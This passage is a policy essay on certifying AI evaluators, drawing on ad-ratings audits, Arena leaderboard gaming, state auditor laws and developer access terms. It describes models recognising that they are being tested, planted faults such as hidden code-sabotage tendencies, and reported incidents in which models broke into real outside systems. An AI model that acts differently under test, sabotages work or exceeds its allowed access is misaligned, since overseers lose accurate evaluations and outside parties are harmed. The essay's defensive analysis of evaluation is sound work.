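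DoubleVerify (2025), which Nielsen has since bought, replied that it removes known bots from the impressions advertisers pay for. It reviewed 115 examples in the report and found no trace of its own measurement in 62. It said it had detected every impression for which it still held full data. More than 90 percent of the examples involved URLScan, a security scanner that doesn't normally identify itself as a bot.

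DoubleVerify also said that its early filter cuts known bots to below 0.03 percent of impressions. Adalytics could still find many examples at that rate, since 0.03 percent of a billion impressions is 300,000. Records made only by bots are useful for finding failures, but not for measuring what share of all advertising goes to bots.

The most important disagreement was over whether advertisers had paid for impressions served to declared bots. Adalytics wrote that invoices suggested they had, while DoubleVerify said customers don't pay for them. MRC audits can't settle this because they don't cover billing. The council acknowledged that a material amount of the more sophisticated bot traffic very likely goes undetected.

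DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*, Adalytics answered that its report covered only filtering before bids and never implied that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for specific bot impressions. In April 2026 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, partly because of the sentence about invoices. Law professor Tushnet notes that the judge also doubted parts of DoubleVerify's case (*despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, 2026).

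The MRC said it would add some of Adalytics' observations to its required tests. Its auditors already run designed test activity through live systems. The MRC discourages blocking bots before bids are made, because a bot's operator can learn from each refusal how the bot was detected. AI evaluators face a similar problem when they tell a developer exactly which test questions exposed a fault.

### Picking the best of many private tests

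Arena, which ranks models by users' votes in comparisons between unnamed models, has let developers test unreleased models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. A developer could publish the score of the version it released and withhold the other scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the rankings.

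Choosing the highest of several scores favours luck as well as quality. If *N* equally good models get scores that vary around the same average with standard deviation *σ*, the expected highest score is

average + *c* × *σ*

where *c* grows with *N*. For scores that follow a bell curve, *c* is about 1.5 for 10 models, 1.9 for 20 and 2.0 for 27.

The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on *σ*. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the formula above, these imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so neither simulated gain is a reliable estimate of what Meta gained.

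Their experiments on the live site are more informative. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, then called LMArena, said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise. Each copy's margin was about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only 53 percent of votes, but it could move a model up several places.

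Arena also argued that the error fades as new users vote, and put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. New votes do remove the luck, but a developer that tailored its model to voters' tastes keeps that advantage. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. Developers who release a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it is the one they will release to the public. Arena also lists the models it has retired. But developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Singh and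 colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of versions tested, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score.

### When test items leak

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Suppose a model can pass 60 percent of unfamiliar tasks. If 40 of the 200 tasks in a test have leaked and the model passes all of those, it will score 68 percent. New tasks of the same difficulty can expose the inflated score only if the evaluator has kept them secret.

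Companies can also raise a model's score by training it on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate set of 500 prompts. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that models would gain as much in Arena's own rankings. Still, the result shows that a test score can rise without a similar improvement elsewhere.

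Developers have had unequal access to such data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7 percent. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers of the tested models to help them improve those models. This is a reasonable service to developers, but it makes Arena less useful as an independent test.

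### Safeguards an accreditor could demand

An accreditor could make the following safeguards a condition of approving an AI evaluation.

| Safeguard | What the evaluator would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Secret samples | Keep some tasks from developers and replace any that leak | Tampering with the sample, including training on its questions |
| Limits on repeated private tests | Cap the versions a developer can enter for one published result | Choosing the luckiest score |
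| Disclosure of withdrawn results | Publish how many versions the developer tested, and their scores | Hiding failures |
| Surprise checks | Test the released model without notice, and plant known violations to see whether monitoring catches them | Special behaviour during a test, and failure to detect false or harmful activity |

Secret tasks need an outside check, because otherwise everyone has to trust the evaluator that wrote them. An auditor could inspect a random sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator should also record who has seen each task so that it can trace a leak, just as BARC would need to trace a leaked address.

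Limits on private testing suit a public ranking better than a safety test. Developers should test unfinished models for dangerous behaviour as often as they can, and a cap could discourage that. Repeated testing becomes dangerous when a developer uses it to get a pass. If a test wrongly clears dangerous models 5 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a developer that submits ten equally dangerous versions has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. Requiring the developer to pick one passing version for a second test with new tasks cuts the chance of clearing a dangerous model to about 2 percent. The developer could test as much as it liked beforehand but would have to disclose the earlier failures.

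AI models can sometimes recognise a test, so a surprise check should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, for example by using an ordinary customer account. Using such an account also lets the evaluator check whether the public is getting the model it tested. If a developer uses a model only internally, the evaluator would need advance permission to choose the time and tasks itself.

The accreditor should also set the penalties in advance. Ratings firms hesitated to delete the figures of stations that paid them, and an evaluator might hesitate to withdraw a developer's result for the same reason. If the accreditation rules required withdrawal whenever a developer trained on secret tasks or submitted a model other than the one it released, the evaluator would have less room to be lenient.

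## Who can be certified as an AI evaluator, and on what test?

An accreditor can impose safeguards like these only if evaluators need its approval or want it enough to accept them. In September 2026 California became the first state to set up official recognition of AI auditors, through two laws that cover auditors' staff, independence and records at some length but contain much less about whether an auditor's tests work.

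### California's two laws

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must set out its qualifications, list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and supply documents that let the agency check its claims.

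The agency must consider at least four things about each applicant: whether it can assess an AI system's risks and identify the methods it uses, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, whether it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the developers it assesses. An applicant might satisfy all four with a test that misses most of what it is meant to detect. Because the list is only a minimum, the agency could add a criterion for how much of this the test detects.

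The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation for failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. Using an outdated test might count as a failure to follow standards or as evidence of incompetence, but the law doesn't specifically mention outdated tests.

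Since developers don't have to hire an IVO, designation has little direct legal effect. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Some developers may decide such evidence is worth the price of an audit.

AB 1405 restricts entry more tightly, though it is looser about quality. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must file its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of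 its protocols, but this requirement apparently doesn't apply to an auditor that makes no such claims.

An auditor can register without an official judging its competence, but the law requires registered auditors to assign competent staff and keep their evidence for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state accountancy board.

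AB 1405 keeps unregistered firms out of the market, as a licence would, but does not require the examination people expect a licence to involve. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by a group that supported the laws, describes them as creating a state licensing process for IVOs. That description is too generous, because designation is voluntary and registration mostly involves filing documents.

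AB 1405 may not apply to much of the work that METR or Apollo Research does. A covered AI audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed its published safety framework would count, but measuring how well a model can carry out a cyberattack probably would not, unless a law required that measurement.

SB 813 is less clear about whether an organisation that only tests models can be designated as an IVO. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as somebody who conducts covered audits, but another clause says an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to settle the question.

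An earlier version of SB 813 covered the tests in more detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a state commission that would have written two tiers of standards, a minimum tier for compliance with the law and an advanced tier for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

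The final law has neither the commission nor the tiers. Instead, the agency must consider standards that others have written and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois has required audits without first deciding who is fit to do them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that the governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, in July. From 2028, developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The California committee's analysis mentions no state approval of these auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may be difficult in the first year because frontier AI has hardly any.

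The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own safety framework. Suppose a framework allows release if a model completes fewer than 30 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model completes 25 percent. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed its rule, but whether 30 percent was a safe limit is a separate and much harder question.

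| Measure | Latest known status | Who may do the work |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Anyone, with voluntary designation; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Only registered auditors, for covered AI audits from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | An independent third party the developer hires |
| Virginia study | Enacted; report due 1 November 2026 | No rule yet |
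| New York S 10373 | In committee in late July 2026 | Any verifier without a financial stake until 2029, then only accredited ones |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Competent third parties for compliance audits; licensed IVOs for assessments of adequacy |

As introduced, Virginia's bill would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). The version that passed, in *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), instead directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, including whether metrics exist for levels of risk. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Connecticut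 has chosen a pilot programme under SB 5.

New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require large developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Verifiers would not need accreditation at first, but a state office would write accreditation rules by July 2028, and from January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work. Accreditation would depend on expertise in both corporate compliance and model safety, and on how the verifier handles conflicts of interest. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee in May, and FastDemocracy's *A 11636* (2026) shows that a matching Assembly bill went to committee on 29 July.

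Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed two versions of a federal scheme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs to audit whether developers complied with the law and to assess whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. Its sections on transparency and IVOs would expire after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out, so an evaluator would have to decide whether to hire staff for a licence that might soon have no legal effect.

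The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates the two jobs. Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer could perform the yearly compliance audit of a "large" developer, one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only a licensed IVO could assess whether safeguards were adequate, and only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need that assessment. The division makes sense because plenty of accountants could check whether a company followed its own written rules, but very few people could tell whether those rules would prevent a catastrophe.

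In June, Anthropic proposed that government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, as the California committee reported. But a draft bill that the company later circulated in Congress would require no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The White House was considering a different approach, an independent regulator to vet models with input from industry, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

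### What private standards check

Evaluators and standards bodies have written their own rules, which California's agency will presumably study. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It applies to the arrangement between an evaluator and a developer, so an evaluator could have all the access it wanted and complete freedom to publish, and still use a poor test.

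The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 covers the competence and impartiality of firms that certify AI management systems, and how those firms conduct audits. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and records through which a company manages its AI work. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what it should contain. A certificate shows customers that a qualified firm examined how a developer manages AI, but it can be issued without anyone having tested whether a particular model is dangerous.

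Brundage and colleagues grade audits rather than auditors. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels help readers tell a brief review from a deep one, but two audits at the same level could still differ a good deal in the quality of their tests.

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer chooses the evaluator and decides in the first instance whether that evaluator qualifies. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate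 information security. The code also sets a demanding standard for the evaluations themselves, which should be internally and externally valid and reproducible.

| Scheme | People | Organisation | Procedure | Whether the method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Technical expertise | Independence and conflicts of interest | Proposed methods | Not on the minimum list |
| AB 1405 | A duty to assign competent staff | Independence | Operating procedure on file | Basis for any claims the auditor makes |
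| New York S 10373 | Compliance and technical expertise | Conflicts of interest | Left to regulations | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act licence | Technical qualifications | Independence from the AI industry | A full assessment plan | An official must find the plan adequate |
| AEF-1 | Not its subject | Independence | Access and transparency | Not its subject |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors' competence | Impartiality | Audits of management systems | Not its subject |
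| EU code | Expertise and experience | Information security | Conditions for evaluations | Required, with the developer judging first |

Only the FRONTIER Act would require an official to decide in advance whether an evaluator's method is good enough. Most of the other schemes resemble the Broadcast Rating Council's 1964 rules, which were much better at catching dishonest or careless work than at catching bad methods.

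### Is it too early?

Supporters and opponents of these laws largely agree that the science is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A staff member at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813 and promotes the IVO model, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the field is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs".

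The California Chamber of Commerce saw this as a reason to wait. Its witness called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage uneven audits and create distrust, Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber and three technology trade groups had also written that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive procedures, no framework for auditors' professional conduct, and too few resources for complex audits.

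The warning about the registry is a good one, especially because auditors must display their registration number in their advertising. The state's website has to carry a disclaimer, but many customers will see only the advertisement.

Waiting for the usual standards bodies could also leave evaluators with outdated tests. The Chamber praised organisations that bring together thousands of experts "over many years" to reach consensus. That could work for rules on record-keeping or on how to report a margin of error, which don't depend much on what the latest model can do. But test tasks that took several years to agree on would probably be useless by the time anybody ran them.

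TechNet, a trade association, was more worried about fragmentation. It pointed to the separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and said developers could face conflicting best practices. It objected mainly to the advanced tier of standards, which California later dropped. SB 813 now requires the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits prepared for substantially similar rules.

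The proposals are also more alike than TechNet's argument suggests. The compliance report in the FRONTIER Act covers almost the same things as the one in Illinois: deviations from the rules, internal controls, the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methodology and a signature. An auditor could probably do most of the work once and use it for both reports. States differ more over who may do the audit, so a firm could be accredited in New York, registered in California and unlicensed in Washington.

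Supporters argue that standards will develop only if people start using them. In 2024 Anthropic said that the way to find out what would work was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told California legislators that somebody first had to establish who could credibly evaluate AI and what they should measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had already described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reported the argument that making it a profession could help.

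The early history of ratings favours the supporters on this point. No customer insisted on the standards that the Advertising Research Foundation recommended in 1954, and binding rules came only ten years later, under pressure from Congress. But those rules also drew on an investigation that had found specific faults, and no comparable inquiry has examined AI evaluators' records.

New York's order of events is therefore attractive, because the state could read verifiers' early reports before deciding what accreditation should require. It would need to read them closely, since developers might pick the most lenient verifiers in the meantime.

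The dates in the bill look too tight. Verifiers would have only six months between the deadline for the rules and the day accreditation became compulsory. Nielsen's people meters in Boston took about nine months from their first audit to accreditation, and Nielsen was an established firm dealing with an experienced accreditor. If New York's reviews took as long, no verifier would be ready on time.

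The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because its deadline for adequacy assessments depends on the supply of evaluators. Existing very large developers would have a year from the day the government first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no IVO qualified, the duty wouldn't begin. But a single IVO with room for one client could start the one-year period for every developer. Lawmakers could fix this by starting the period only when licensed IVOs had enough capacity for all these developers.

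California has given itself more time. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the state's laws were a first step towards later audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right about 2027, legislators may be writing those requirements before California's criteria exist.

### Certifying one kind of test

The MRC accredits particular metrics in particular settings, and in radio it decides market by market. AI laws mostly provide for approving a whole organisation. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, one licence would cover risks as different as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The bill lets an IVO subcontract to specialists and provides for expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences. A specialist such as SecureBio would still need a general licence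 or a licensed firm willing to hire it.

A better certificate would name a type of test, such as testing whether a model gives novices useful help with laboratory work on dangerous viruses. California could do this under its current law, because applicants have to list their methods and the agency could limit a designation to the ones it had examined. Testing laboratories in other fields are already accredited in a similar way, for a listed set of tests, under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories.

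An accreditor should approve the way an evaluator writes tasks, keeps them secret, draws out a model's best performance and scores the answers, rather than a fixed set of tasks. The evaluator could then replace tasks that had leaked or become too easy without a new approval, much as Nielsen replaces panel homes without applying for accreditation again. Reviewing each new set of tasks would be too slow. If a review took nine months, a developer that released a model every two months would release four before the review finished.

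The accreditor would also want direct evidence that the method works. MRC auditors can play a known station near a meter and see what it records. Similarly, an AI accreditor could plant a fault in a model, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage certain code, and give the model to an evaluator without revealing what the fault is or whether there is one. Some of the models should have no fault, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by reporting one every time.

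Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, so passing a test based on them shows only that an evaluator can catch the kind of fault the accreditor thought of. Failing is more informative, because an evaluator that misses planted faults is unlikely to find subtler ones.

### When to check again

The MRC's schedule of yearly audits, with a review after any material change, may not be enough for AI evaluators, because a test can stop working even if the evaluator changes nothing. A new model may detect that it is being tested when its predecessor did not, whereas television viewers didn't get better at fooling meters from one season to the next.

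The proposed laws differ in how often they require reviews and updates. New York's office would review its regulations every year. SB 813 originally called for a review of standards at least once a year, but a committee amendment changed this to "regularly" so that the commission wouldn't be constantly reviewing them. A designated IVO has to report changes in its application information to the state once a year, while a registered auditor has 90 days to update its public entry. If an IVO switched to a weaker benchmark a month after its annual report, and the change didn't affect its registry entry, the state might not learn of it for eleven months.

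In addition to a yearly audit, an accreditor could require a new check after certain events. These should include a change in how the evaluator runs or scores the test, a leak of the tasks, and evidence that models can detect when they are being tested. Scores near the top of the scale should also trigger a check, since tasks that models nearly always complete no longer help distinguish between models.

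The check would have to be quick. An accreditor could give the evaluator a newest-generation model with a few planted faults and have an answer within days or weeks, without repeating the full audit. The accreditor would need developers to supply recent models, which they might resist. It could use the best openly available models instead, but those may be less able to hide a fault than the models that most need testing.

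### Provisional and restricted certificates

The MRC can grant conditional accreditation, allow a hiatus, or suspend or revoke accreditation. Most of the AI proposals have fewer options. California's agency can designate an IVO, suspend it or terminate its designation. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence after certain findings, including that technology had made its methods obsolete. An evaluator could then lose its whole licence because one of its tests had become outdated, though regulators might be able to soften this because the bill's rules must also cover corrective action.

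A single pass mark is also a crude way to judge skill. Suppose an accreditor gives each evaluator ten models, each with one planted fault, and requires it to find at least nine of the faults. A good evaluator, with a 90 percent chance of finding each fault, passes only 74 percent of the time if the faults are independent. Lowering the mark to eight raises that to 93 percent, but it also raises the pass rate for a poor evaluator, with a 50 percent chance on each fault, from 1 percent to more than 5 percent.

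An intermediate grade helps. The accreditor could give a full certificate to evaluators who find nine or ten faults, a provisional one to those who find six to eight, and none to those who find five or fewer.

| Result | Good evaluator (90% per fault) | Poor evaluator (50% per fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 74% | 1% |
| Provisional certificate | 26% | 37% |
| No certificate | Less than 1% | 62% |

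Hardly any good evaluators would fail outright, and hardly any poor ones would get a full certificate. A second round of planted faults would resolve most of the provisional cases.

Provisional certificates would suit new types of test as well. An evaluator that has just built a test for a newly discovered risk can't have a long record with it, and waiting for one before recognising the test could leave the risk unexamined for several generations of models. The certificate should expire on a fixed date, because otherwise it could become permanent through neglect.

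Conditional accreditation confused even witnesses at the 2005 Senate hearing on Nielsen's meters. Such confusion would be more serious if the law required developers to use certified evaluators, so any such law should specify whether a provisional certificate is enough. It might accept one for a routine six-monthly report but require a fully certified evaluator before the release of a much more capable model.

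### What a certificate should say

California's SB 813 requires the state to declare that publishing its criteria doesn't endorse any AI system, and California's AB 1405 requires it to declare that registration doesn't endorse the auditor. Neither disclaimer includes a warning that a competent evaluator can follow its method correctly and still reach the wrong answer about a model.

A useful certificate might read: "We checked that this organisation follows its published method for finding sabotage by AI coding agents. It found nine of the ten faults we planted in models released before June 2028. It may miss other faults, and we have not checked the method on later models." This takes longer to read than a seal on a website, but a customer with a newer model would know that the evidence was out of date.

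The FRONTIER Act would have the government promise far more. Before granting a licence, an official would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assessed achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The bill defines a level as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Nobody has a test that can ensure this, partly because weighing benefits against a small chance of mass death is a moral and political judgement as well as a technical one. The official would therefore have to either refuse every applicant or read the words loosely and give a guarantee that the government couldn't support.

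The rules on losing a licence could also distort evaluators' reports. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and could blame the failure on the developer for ignoring it. The safest course would be to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a remedy for each. A developer that received 200 recommendations every six months might have trouble telling which three mattered. An official could check the narrower finding that the IVO's method had detected known faults in recent models and that the IVO had followed it. Relying on that finding would also give the IVO less reason to hide its real concerns in a long list.

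## What must an evaluator see, and what must it disclose?

To check that an evaluator followed its method, an accreditor needs records that the public will probably never see, and the evaluator can't produce them unless the developer opens its own records to the evaluator. Developers have to disclose information to evaluators, evaluators to their accreditors, and all three to customers and the public. Ratings firms and their customers have argued about each of these steps for decades, and some of their hardest arguments have been about who counted the audience.

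### Counting an audience and recalculating it

In September 2016 Facebook disclosed that for two years it had overstated how long people watched videos on its site. It had divided the total time spent watching a video by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, when it should have divided by the number who played it.

Suppose 1,000 people play a video, and 400 leave after one second while 600 stay for 20 seconds. They watch for 12,400 seconds in total, an average of 12.4 seconds each. Dividing the total by only the 600 who reached three seconds gives 20.7 seconds, which is 67 percent too high. The percentage error depends only on the share of people who reach three seconds. Publicis Media, an ad buyer, told its clients that Facebook had put the likely overstatement at 60 to 80 percent, which implies that 56 to 63 percent of people reached three seconds.

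Facebook said the error had not affected what it billed. But advertisers used average viewing time to decide whether to spend money on Facebook's videos or elsewhere, so the mistake could have taken business from its competitors.

An outside firm that received only Facebook's averages could not have found the error. With a record of every play, it could have recalculated the averages and noticed the wrong divisor. Those records would not have helped if Facebook's software had missed some plays or logged plays that never happened. To catch that, the firm would have needed its own count, for example from code it ran in the video player.

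The MRC uses different names for these two kinds of work. Pinelli explained the difference in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, correspondence about Google's video advertising. DoubleVerify and another measurement company, Moat, received YouTube data through a Google system called Ads Data Hub. The MRC audited how Google collected and sent the data, and how the two companies processed it. But it did not consider their work direct independent measurement. In its accreditation letters, the MRC calls the work independent third-party calculation and reporting.

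The two audits together cover much more than either would alone, but the advertiser still relies on a record that Google made. A customer might also not guess that the audits left out Google Video Partners, the websites and apps outside YouTube where Google also places video advertisements. Some outside companies had begun to receive data from those sites and apps, and the MRC was still confirming that they reported it separately and labelled it unaccredited. Pinelli conceded that the MRC needed to be more explicit about what its accreditations exclude.

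AI evaluators also do both kinds of work. They measure when they run their own tasks on a model, and recalculate when they analyse the developer's test logs. Recalculation is sometimes the only option, because an outsider can't observe how a developer's staff used a model over the past six months. But a reader who sees an evaluator's name on a report should be able to tell which numbers the evaluator measured itself.

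### What MRC auditors see, and who else may read it

MRC auditors may inspect raw records from panel homes and anything else that affects the published ratings. Everything a ratings firm gives the MRC is confidential, as the Independent Task Force on Television Measurement noted in 2005, so customers outside the MRC see only what the firm discloses about its methods.

Confidentiality is useful because it keeps panel homes hidden from stations and software from competitors, and it probably also makes firms more candid. Accreditation is voluntary, and a firm that expected to read about its weaknesses in the trade press might show the auditors as little as possible or not seek accreditation at all.

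The rule is awkward, though, because the firm's biggest customers can read the audit report while the public cannot, and some of those customers may be fighting the firm. During the 2004 dispute over local people meters, part of the New York audit leaked, and Nielsen responded with its own account of the results. Outsiders then had only the leaked fragment and Nielsen's summary. The MRC had the full report, but its own rule was an obstacle to publishing it.

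The leak suggests that an audit is hard to keep secret when dozens of organisations with money at stake can read it. It doesn't prove that audits should be public, since a full report could have exposed panel homes or trade secrets. But if the MRC had published a short summary with each decision, readers could have compared the leaked passages with that summary as well as with Nielsen's version.

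### Europe's disclosure rule

The European Union has made some of this disclosure compulsory. Article 24 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since 8 August 2025, requires anyone who measures media audiences to follow principles that include transparency, impartiality, comparability and verifiability.

The Act places more specific duties on "proprietary" systems, which it defines as those that don't follow standards agreed through industry self-regulation. An example is an online platform that counts its own audience by its own rules. Joint industry committees that follow agreed standards are exempt. The operator of a proprietary system must give media companies and advertisers detailed, up-to-date information about its method, free of charge. An independent auditor must examine both the method and how the operator applies it once a year.

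A media company can also ask for the results for its own content, including unaggregated data. In 2016, a right like this might have let a publisher recalculate its average viewing time from individual plays and find Facebook's mistake.

Article 24 is weaker on public disclosure. It protects trade secrets, does not require anyone to publish the audit, and entitles media companies, advertisers and the parties they authorise to information, but not viewers or researchers. It also does not specify who picks the auditor. The article sets no fine, so much will depend in practice on national regulators, which it requires to encourage codes of conduct.

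The distinction between agreed and proprietary methods could be useful in AI. If a developer relies on a private test that it wrote and scored itself, a law could require it to disclose more than a developer that uses a test under joint control. That would give developers a reason to adopt common tests while leaving them free to invent better ones.

### What developers show evaluators

Until recently, evaluators often had limited access and very little time. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, under growing public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better documented than OpenAI's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access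 to internal tools, similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Inside access matters because some failures don't show up in the product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. An outside evaluator could have tested the filters on the public product throughout that period without learning of the gap.

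Even an evaluator with deep access depends on the developer's ability to find its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a subsequent search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found no further incidents of similar severity.

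If METR had received only the original 141,000 transcripts, it could have analysed them perfectly and still missed the fourth incident. An evaluator should therefore ask how the developer chose the material it handed over, and should be able to search the underlying systems itself. The episode also suggests that preparing records for an outsider can make a company examine them more closely.

Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs not only access but also control over its methods, its interpretation of the results and what it publishes. An evaluator that loses access when a project ends can't repeat its tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

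Publication has been the most contentious term. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic explains that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as information about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues wrote that tensions over publication were already threatening the independence of these evaluations.

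Anthropic has a fair case for some control over what METR publishes, because an evaluator may not realise that a harmless-looking number would help a competitor. But a category as broad as commercial sensitivity could also cover facts that are merely embarrassing, and Anthropic, which has the most to lose, decides what to remove. METR's main protection is its right to disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

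### METR and the August 2026 risk report

METR's reviews of one Anthropic report show how much these terms matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses at length the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February.

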